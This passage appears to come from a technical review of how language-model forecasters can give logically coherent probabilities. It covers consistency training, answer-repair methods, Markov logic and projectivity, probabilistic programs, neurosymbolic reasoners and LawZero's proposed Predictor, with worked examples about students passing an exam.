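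Andrews also reviews recent training experiments. Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward accurate forecasts, and violations of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks fell even though the reward didn't include consistency. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. Both methods partly guard against uninformative answers, because a model that always outputs 0.5 scores poorly on accuracy and doesn't match the Bayesian reasoner.

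Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a measure of self-consistency. A coherent forecaster's current credence should equal the average of the credences it would hold after seeing each possible piece of evidence, weighted by how likely that evidence is. The training reduced violations of this rule, but a forecaster who ignores all evidence would also satisfy it, so the rule alone doesn't protect against uninformative answers. None of these experiments, as Andrews describes them, involved quantified claims.

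### Correcting the answers afterwards

A system can also leave the model unchanged and replace its incoherent answers with nearby coherent ones, a step called projection. Choosing the coherent answers that minimize the sum of squared changes guarantees a better Brier score whatever the truth is, by the accuracy theorem described earlier. For a claim and its negation, this projection splits any excess or shortfall from a total of 1 equally between the two answers. For one claim in two wordings, it averages the answers.

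Dragonevskiy applied projection to the untrained 1.5B model on 206 pairs about real facts. The share of answers on the correct side of 0.5 rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for negation pairs, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for reworded pairs. Dragonevskiy says the share fell because averaging moves an estimate that is close to chance further from the truth. Averaging can do this to one answer in a pair, but it reduces the pair's combined squared error whenever the two answers disagree.

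The percentages can fall because they depend only on which side of 0.5 each answer is on. Suppose a claim is true and the model's credence in it is 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in the other. Averaging changes both to 0.45, so the number of correct answers falls from one to none, even though the total squared error falls from 0.625 to 0.605. If the credences were 0.65 and 0.45, averaging would raise the number of correct answers from one to two. Projection therefore improves the credences slightly, but it doesn't reliably improve yes/no decisions based on them.

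*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) derives a different repair from a simulated market. The model's credences are the opening prices. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to q earns ln(q/p) if the claim is true and ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] if it is false. The trader chooses the new prices that maximize the worst-case profit, and these become the repaired credences.

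For a claim and its negation, the repaired odds are the geometric mean of the odds that the two answers imply. In the earlier example of 0.9 for "Ana passed" and 0.3 for "Ana failed", the answers imply odds of 9 to 1 and 7 to 3 that she passed. Their geometric mean is √(9 × 7/3), or about 4.6 to 1, which gives the same probabilities, 0.82 and 0.18, as the repair under the logarithmic score. The trader earns about 0.067 whether Ana passed or failed, well above the threshold of 0.01 at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed.

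Like log-odds, this measure is more sensitive to conflicts near 0 and 1. The trader earns about 0.0055 from credences of 0.01 and 0.97, but only 0.0004 from 0.50 and 0.48. The repair may therefore work better than projection for forecasts of rare dangers.

Neither repair shows which of the original answers was wrong. Both also require asking several questions to answer one, and require information about how the questions are logically related. Repairing a few claims at a time can create conflicts with other claims. For example, if a system adjusts the credence that Ana passed so that it and the credence that she didn't pass sum to 1, the new figure may be lower than the credence that all three students passed. Repairing the whole set at once avoids this, but again requires searching through many possible worlds.

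### Recovering probabilities from inside the network

A model might contain more coherent probabilities than those in its answers. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for them in Gemma-2-9b, using 1,728 questions about dice events and their complements, such as rolling a 5 and rolling any other number. From each question they took an embedding, the list of numbers in the network's last layer at the final token.

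They trained a second network to compress each embedding into a few variables and then reconstruct it. They also required that reversing the sign of the first variable should produce the embedding of the complementary question. That variable, z, then behaves like log-odds:

P = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ)

Negating z turns P into 1 − P, so a question and its complement get probabilities that add up to 1 if the network encodes them with exactly opposite values of z. The training didn't use the correct probabilities or the ones Gemma stated.

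| Method, on 480 new dice questions and their complements | Average miss from a total of 1 | Correlation with true probabilities | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's stated probabilities | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated probabilities divided by their total | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Probabilities recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate, though they did correlate with the truth. Without the sign-reversal step, the average miss was 0.346, so that constraint was responsible for the coherence. A simple linear probe fitted the training questions perfectly but failed on the new ones, with an average miss of 0.85.

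Dividing each pair of stated probabilities by its total was simpler than the embedding method and gave even more coherent results. It doesn't guarantee accuracy, and the mean squared error rose slightly, though the increase was not statistically significant. Adjusting both probabilities by the same amount to make them sum to 1 could not have raised the error, because the true probabilities are coherent. Zhu and colleagues also found that putting both questions in one prompt and letting Gemma reason before answering improved both coherence and accuracy. The embedding method is therefore more interesting as evidence about what the network contains than as a practical correction.

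It would also be hard to extend to quantified claims. A single change of sign can represent the relation between a question and its negation, but it can't represent "everyone passed", which depends on every student's result and on how those results are connected.

### What "all" and "some" would add to training

If the training questions listed the students, a bettor's profit could serve as a penalty for incoherent credences in "everyone passed", but the penalty would be weak for long lists. As shown earlier, with thirty students, a credence 0.1 below its lower bound yields a profit of only about 0.003 per unit staked. When the credences in a claim and its negation miss a total of 1 by 0.1, the penalty is 0.05, so training would put much more pressure on correcting that conflict. Limiting each bet to one unit, instead of limiting the total staked to one unit, would make the penalty 0.1 in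 both cases.

Adding quantified claims wouldn't automatically prevent the collapse to 0.5. A model could coherently give 0.5 to each student passing, to "everyone passed" and to "someone passed", because these answers match a distribution in which all the students pass or all fail, each with probability 0.5. Giving 0.5 to every comparison of age is also coherent, because it matches a distribution in which one age order and its reverse each have probability 0.5.

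Asking whether exactly one student passed would reveal the collapse. With three students, "exactly one passed" and "everyone passed" can't both be true, and each implies that someone passed. If both have a credence of 0.5, "someone passed" must have a credence of 1. But logical questions can't reveal the error in a model that gives a credence of 1 to every claim true in a single wrong world and 0 to every other claim, so the training would also need universal and existential claims whose truth values are already known.

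## Systems that derive every answer from one model of the world

A system can hold one probability distribution over possible worlds and answer every question by adding up the probabilities of the worlds in which the claim is true. Its answers are then coherent by construction, whereas repair methods start from separate judgements and try to reconcile them. However, the distribution may be wrong, and the sums may be too long to calculate.

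A system can approximate its probabilities and still be coherent. Suppose it draws 1,000 worlds at random from its distribution and answers each question with the share of those worlds in which the claim is true. If it uses the same 1,000 worlds every time, its answers are exactly coherent, because they are all averages over the same worlds. If it draws new worlds for each question, a claim and its negation might get 0.71 and 0.31, which add up to more than 1. The drawback of reusing one sample is that a claim with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly be false in all 1,000 worlds and get a credence of 0.

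### Markov logic

Nobody can write down a separate probability for each world unless the domain is tiny. Relational probability models solve this with general rules that define a distribution for any finite domain. One of the best known is Markov logic, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2006. It gives each formula a number called a weight. Weitkämper (2021), in *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression*, states the definition:

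P(world) = exp(Σᵢ wᵢnᵢ) / Z

Here wᵢ is the weight of formula i, and nᵢ is the number of ways to fill in its variables that make it true in that world. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A positive weight makes a world more probable the more often the formula is true in it, but doesn't rule out worlds where the formula is sometimes false.

*Inference, Learning, and Population Size* (Jaeger and Schulte, 2018) describes a network whose members may be red. The formula "x and y are linked and both are red" has a weight of 1.2, and the formula "x and y are linked and only x is red" has a weight of −0.2. Red members therefore tend to be linked to other red members. The formulas contain no names of individual members, so a developer can learn the weights from one network and apply them to another.

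### When a bigger class changes the prediction about Ana

Using the same weights for domains of different sizes can produce strange results. Suppose the only formula is "x passed and x trusts y", with a weight of 0.1, and it applies to every ordered pair of students, including each student paired with themselves.

If Ana failed, the formula is false for all her pairs. Each of her n possible relations of trust can then hold or not, with equal weight, which contributes a factor of 1 + 1 = 2. If she passed, each relation that holds multiplies the world's weight by e^0.1, so the factor is 1 + e^0.1, or about 2.105. The odds that she passed are therefore:

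P(Ana passed) / P(Ana failed) = [(1 + e^0.1) / 2]ⁿ ≈ 1.0526ⁿ

| Students in the domain | Ana passed | Everyone passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

The probability that Ana passed rises from 0.63 to 0.99 when the class grows from 10 to 100, with no new information about her. Weitkämper proves for a nearly identical formula that the limit is 1 for every positive weight, so in a large enough domain the weight learned from data makes almost no difference. The probability that everyone passed first falls and then rises as the class grows, because the results are independent in this model and each student's probability of passing eventually approaches 1 fast enough to outweigh the added students.

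Each row of the table is coherent on its own. A system could combine the rows by treating the class size as unknown, but it would then treat news that the class is large as strong evidence that Ana passed. The system becomes incoherent if, to save time, it builds a new domain for each question from the names in it. It would then give 0.51 to the claim that Ana passed and 0.55 to the claim that all of 100 named students, including Ana, passed. A bettor could buy a bet on the first claim, sell one on the second and be sure of a profit. "One model of the world" therefore has to mean one distribution over one domain, and using the same set of formulas for every question is not enough.

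Dividing the weight by the size of the class keeps Ana's probability at about 0.51 for every class size in this example, but Weitkämper shows that this method can fail when a formula has parts with different numbers of connections. For the formula "the exam was easy, x passed and x trusts y" in a class of n students, the claim about the exam is involved in n² pairs and the claim that Ana passed in only n. Dividing the weight by n² pulls Ana's probability towards 1/2 whatever the weight was, while dividing it by n would not offset the n² connections of the claim about the exam.

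No weight makes the small model match the large one exactly, even for the simpler formula. Jaeger and Schulte show this by supposing that Ana and Ben trust neither themselves nor each other. In a class of two, the formula is then false for both students, and Ana's probability of passing is exactly 1/2 for every weight. In a class of ten, Ana may still trust the other eight, and with a weight of 0.1 her probability of passing is about 0.60.

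### Projectivity and what it costs

Jaeger and Schulte connect the problem to projectivity, a property from statistics. A family of distributions, one for each domain size, is projective if taking the distribution for a larger domain and ignoring all but any m individuals gives the distribution for a domain of size m. Their definition also requires that swapping names makes no difference. Their example is a Facebook group of 100 members. If Facebook gains another 1,000 users, predictions about the group shouldn't change unless we know something specific about the new users.

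For example, suppose every order of birth is equally likely. Removing people from a random order leaves a random order of the rest, so the family of distributions is projective, and the probability that Ana is older than Ben is 1/2 in a class of any size. The probability that Ana is the oldest in a class of n people is 1/n. Projectivity allows this dependence on class size because it constrains only claims about named individuals, and "Ana is older than everyone else" is a universal claim about the whole class.

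Projectivity also lets a system answer a quantifier-free question about two students by considering only those two, however large the school is. For an unlimited domain, the probabilities of all quantifier-free claims are consistent with each other, and Gaifman's theorem extends them to claims with quantifiers. Markov logic with fixed weights generally lacks this guarantee.

The price is a loss of expressive power. Jaeger and Schulte prove that a Markov logic model is projective if, within each formula, all the parts contain exactly the same variables. "x trusts y and y trusts x" is allowed, so a model can make trust tend to be mutual. "x passed and x trusts y" is not allowed, because only one part mentions y. As a result, whether Ana passed must be independent of whether she trusts Ben. Transitivity is excluded too, since it links claims about three different pairs, so the restricted language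 can't express even the random order of births. (The restriction guarantees projectivity, but some projective families don't satisfy it.)

Models in which influence has a direction can express more. Their rules can first determine who passed and then make trust more likely between two students who both passed. But they can't let Ana's chance of passing depend on how many classmates she trusts, because each new classmate could then change it. *An asymptotic analysis of probabilistic logic programming* (2021) proves that every projective probabilistic logic program is equivalent to one in a restricted form, so clever programming can't avoid this limit.

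Projectivity excludes some realistic cases. If each student trusts about five others regardless of the school's size, the probability that Ana trusts Ben must fall as the school grows. Jaeger and Schulte list such sparse networks among the models that aren't projective. Also, if illness spreads by contact, the number of people Ana meets should affect her risk.

For models with a direction of influence, Weitkämper suggests a compromise, making the log-odds that Ana passed depend on the proportion of students she trusts rather than the number. Her probability of passing can still change with class size, but as the class grows it approaches a limit that depends on the weights, and he gives an algorithm for calculating that limit. He recommends this scaling when the training data are a random sample from a larger population. In other cases the number itself may matter, so the choice requires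 knowledge of the subject.

Calculation remains difficult even with a suitable model, because relations produce so many worlds. The odds for Ana took only one line to calculate because the students were interchangeable. Lifted inference methods exploit such symmetries automatically, but as Weitkämper points out, the task is inherently hard and no method is fast in every case. His limiting probabilities are a shortcut for large domains, because the time needed to calculate them doesn't grow with the domain.

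### Programs that a language model writes

Someone still has to write the formulas and choose the numbers. A language model could do this from a description in ordinary language and leave the calculation to other software. It might write a probabilistic program, a set of rules in which some facts are random.

For the exam, the model might write a program in which the exam is easy with probability 0.7, and each student independently passes an easy exam with probability 0.95 and a hard one with probability 0.6. The software then calculates the answers:

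P(Ana passed) = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.845

P(all three passed) = 0.7 × 0.95³ + 0.3 × 0.6³ ≈ 0.665

These probabilities satisfy every rule of probability, including the law of total probability, which current models often violated in Potash's experiments. The program is projective, so adding students doesn't change Ana's probability of 0.845. It also includes a common cause, which makes the students' results dependent. Treating them as independent would have given 0.603 for all three.

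The guarantee covers only answers from the same program. Suppose the model writes a new program in each session, and sets the probability that the exam is easy to 0.5 when asked about Ana but to 0.9 when asked about all three students. The answers are 0.775 for Ana and 0.793 for all three, which is incoherent because the probability for all three cannot exceed the probability for Ana. Both calculations are correct, and the conflict comes entirely from the translation into code. Storing one program for all users would remove this conflict. But to answer a question about something the program leaves out, such as whether Ana revised, the model would have to add rules that fit the old ones and don't change the answers users have already received.

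Translation can also go wrong without causing any incoherence. If the user means everyone in the class and the model's code covers only those who sat the exam, the software will give coherent answers about the wrong group.

### Language models as judges for a formal reasoner

Another kind of hybrid combines rules written by people with a neural network that evaluates the basic facts. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) built a reasoner that queries a language model about one atomic claim at a time. An atomic claim applies a property or relation to named things, without "and", "all" or other logical words. The reasoner works out claims containing "all" by rule, so the model never evaluates them separately.

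The reasoner checks whether the model can verify each atomic claim and whether it can refute it. Each answer can be yes, no or undefined, which gives nine possible pairs. A claim counts as true if the model can verify it and can't refute it. If the model can do both, its answers contradict each other, and if it can do neither, its knowledge is incomplete. In one example, the model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, because the answer depends on whether indigenous peoples and Norse explorers count as its discoverers.

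Classical logic can't safely use contradictory judgements, because a contradiction implies every claim. Ordinary probability theory can't use them either. If a model gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, a probabilistic reasoner must first discard or adjust one of the figures. Allen and colleagues therefore chose a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction about opioids has no consequences for unrelated claims about asthma.

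The reasoner provably remains sound and complete when it uses a language model, as long as each atomic claim keeps the same value throughout. Sound means that it derives only what follows from its premises, and complete means that it can derive everything that follows from them. A language model may answer differently when asked again, so the system takes a majority vote over repeated answers and stores the result permanently.

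Storing an answer keeps it from changing but doesn't make it consistent with the other stored answers. The model might verify three age comparisons that form a circle, and the system would store all three. A reasoner would detect the conflict only if it had a rule for transitivity. The system also stores "Ana is older than Ben" and "Ben is younger than Ana" as separate entries, which agree only if a rule connects them or the model happens to give matching answers. Two copies of the system could store different answers to the same question.

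The system also has to present each formula in a form the language model can judge. Allen and colleagues describe three methods: showing the model the formula itself, fitting it into a sentence template, or having a language model write the sentence. They warn that the last method adds another source of error. Their own system shows the formula itself, so it relies on the model to understand the notation.

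An extended version with the same title, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), reports tests on claims derived from two sets of factual questions, GPQA and SimpleQA. Asking the model separately whether a claim could be verified and whether it could be refuted improved the macro-F1 score, which combines two kinds of error and averages over the classes, by about 6 percentage points over asking a single question. But the system answered fewer questions, because it abstained when the model's judgements were contradictory or uncertain. In a collection of 228 stated and 712 inferred claims about the safety of medicines, the system found 92 contradictions that corresponded to medically significant errors, such as an inference that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma, and it could still reason about the other claims.

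This is useful for finding errors, but the reasoner produces truth values, not credences. It can mark the evidence about a drug as conflicting, but a doctor can't use it to find out whether the risk is 1% or 30%. DeepProbLog, a 2018 system in which neural networks supply probabilities to a logic program, does produce credences. Languages of this kind treat the basic random facts as independent, so if a network gives each of three students a 0.9 probability of passing and the program adds nothing else, the probability that all three pass is 0.729. This answer is coherent, but it would be far too low if the three had studied together and were almost sure to get the same result.

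### LawZero's proposed Predictor

A much more ambitious proposal comes from LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a single distribution to answer questions about anything that language can describe. The aim is a system that forecasts accurately without acquiring goals of its own, and most of the paper concerns that safety argument. The system's core, the Predictor, would be a neural network trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the distribution that results from updating a prior on all the training data.

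The distribution covers statement-variables. Each variable represents a statement in natural language, mathematics or code that is definitely true or false, and equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. For example, "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" has a variable. "Red is the best color" does not, but the statement that a particular person prefers red does.

Before training, a process called contextualization would separate facts from reports. A direct measurement or a proved theorem would enter the data as a fact, and most other text would enter as a record that someone wrote it. If one author writes that Ana passed and another writes that she failed, both records are true. Whether Ana passed is a separate, unobserved variable that helps explain why each author wrote what they did. This addresses the problem of the two camps of writers, in which a text predictor's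 credence depended on the style of the question. The Predictor would estimate whether Ana passed rather than how the next author is likely to continue.

For a question about y given x, the target is:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where Dₙ is the training data and P₀ is the prior. The prior spreads probability over causal models, which are programs that determine each variable from a finite number of others and some random noise. Every causal model has a positive prior probability, with more for those that have shorter descriptions, for example. This plays a role similar to the Cournot condition, since evidence can't raise a probability that starts at zero. Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that at least one of the models is correct.

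They require a training penalty that is zero when the Predictor's answers equal the posterior's and positive otherwise. Unlike a bettor's profit, this penalty would also discourage answers that are coherent but useless, such as 0.5 for everything. But nobody can calculate the posterior, so a real training method would have to approach it indirectly.

### Averaging over possible explanations

The Predictor could answer a question in one step or reason through intermediate statements. For the second method, another trained component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements, which are unobserved claims that might bear on the answer. The Predictor judges how probable they are, and the system averages its answers over the possibilities. With one latent statement z, the average approximates:

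Q(y | x) ≈ Q(z | x) × Q(y | x, z) + Q(not z | x) × Q(y | x, not z)

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. If y is "Ana passed" and z is "the exam was easy", the earlier figures give 0.845 again. In mathematics, z might be a sketch of a proof, which could justify more confidence in a conjecture than a direct guess would. When someone has claimed that a drug works, the Explainer must include "the drug works" among its latent statements, so that training improves the Predictor's estimate of the fact as well as of the report.

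Averaging makes an answer obey the law of total probability for the latent statements that the system used, but it doesn't make that answer consistent with others. For example, the Explainer might propose "the exam was easy" for a question about Ana and "the class had a good teacher" for a question about everyone, so the two averages would depend on different judgements. The average also isn't guaranteed to be better than a direct answer. In Potash's tests it usually wasn't, though those models hadn't had the kind of training LawZero proposes.

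### "All" as one more basic statement

The Predictor's query language combines basic statements using only "not" and "and". These are enough to express "or", and "all" for a short list of names. But the language has no quantifiers, so "every student in the country passed" is a single basic statement with its own variable, just like "Ana passed".

Nothing in the definition of the language connects the two. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their causal models don't handle logical constraints natively, and give the example of a mass in kilograms and the same mass in pounds. Their space of possible worlds contains every combination of truth values that the causal models allow. Unless a causal model rules it out, there is a possible world in which every student in the country passed and Ana, one of those students, failed. Even the exact posterior could then give the universal claim a higher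 probability than one of its instances, while obeying every rule for "not" and "and". A tester who relies on propositional logic has the same difficulty.

The system would have to learn the connection between a universal claim and its instances from data. It plausibly could, because texts often draw conclusions about individuals from general claims, and a causal model that includes this connection would explain those texts better. The model can make the universal claim a cause of each instance, so that Ana can't fail if everyone passes, but it can't calculate the truth of the universal claim directly from infinitely many instances, because each variable depends on only finitely many others. The design therefore doesn't by itself guarantee the Gaifman condition.

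### Coherence as a target

Bengio and colleagues say that the Predictor will never represent a consistent probability distribution exactly. A minor reason is that they restrict its answers to numbers strictly between 0 and 1 to keep training stable, but coherence requires exactly 1 for "Ana passed or she didn't". The main reason is that the posterior is far too complex to calculate, since calculating it would mean comparing every causal model that the system's language can describe.

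Their paper also describes requirements that no working system yet meets. It specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. They assume that the Predictor will understand statements as intended and that facts will explain the data better than reports alone, and they want future experiments to test both assumptions.

Critics can therefore object that coherence by construction is useless if nobody can carry out the construction. The paper restricts questions to a maximum length, which avoids the theorem that no program can be coherent about all of arithmetic but doesn't make the calculations feasible. Bengio and colleagues reply that an approximation can be good enough if the system leaves a margin for error and abstains when its uncertainty is large. Suppose a hospital will approve a treatment only if the posterior probability of serious harm is below 0.10, and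 the Predictor's error is at most 0.03. The hospital can then safely approve treatments for which the Predictor's answer is below 0.07.

The same reasoning limits incoherence. If every answer in a set is within 0.03 of a coherent distribution, a bettor's guaranteed profit is at most 0.03 per unit staked. Large errors could still occur on unusual questions. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough training, the share of ordinary questions on which the Predictor is far from the posterior shrinks towards zero. They prove that unjustified confidence, such as an answer above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, then also becomes rare. But a bettor would look for the rare questions on which the Predictor is wrong.

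Abstention works only if the system can tell when its approximation is poor, and it can't tell this from the probability it gives. A probability of 0.5 is exactly right for a fair coin and is no reason to abstain, while a probability of 0.99 about a long calculation may be badly wrong. The system needs a separate estimate of its own error, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

A large gap between the direct answer and the average over latent statements may be a warning sign. Allen and colleagues built a reasoner that scored better when it abstained on contradictory judgements, which is modest evidence for this approach. However, this check would miss any error that both answers share, and users get no answer when the system abstains.
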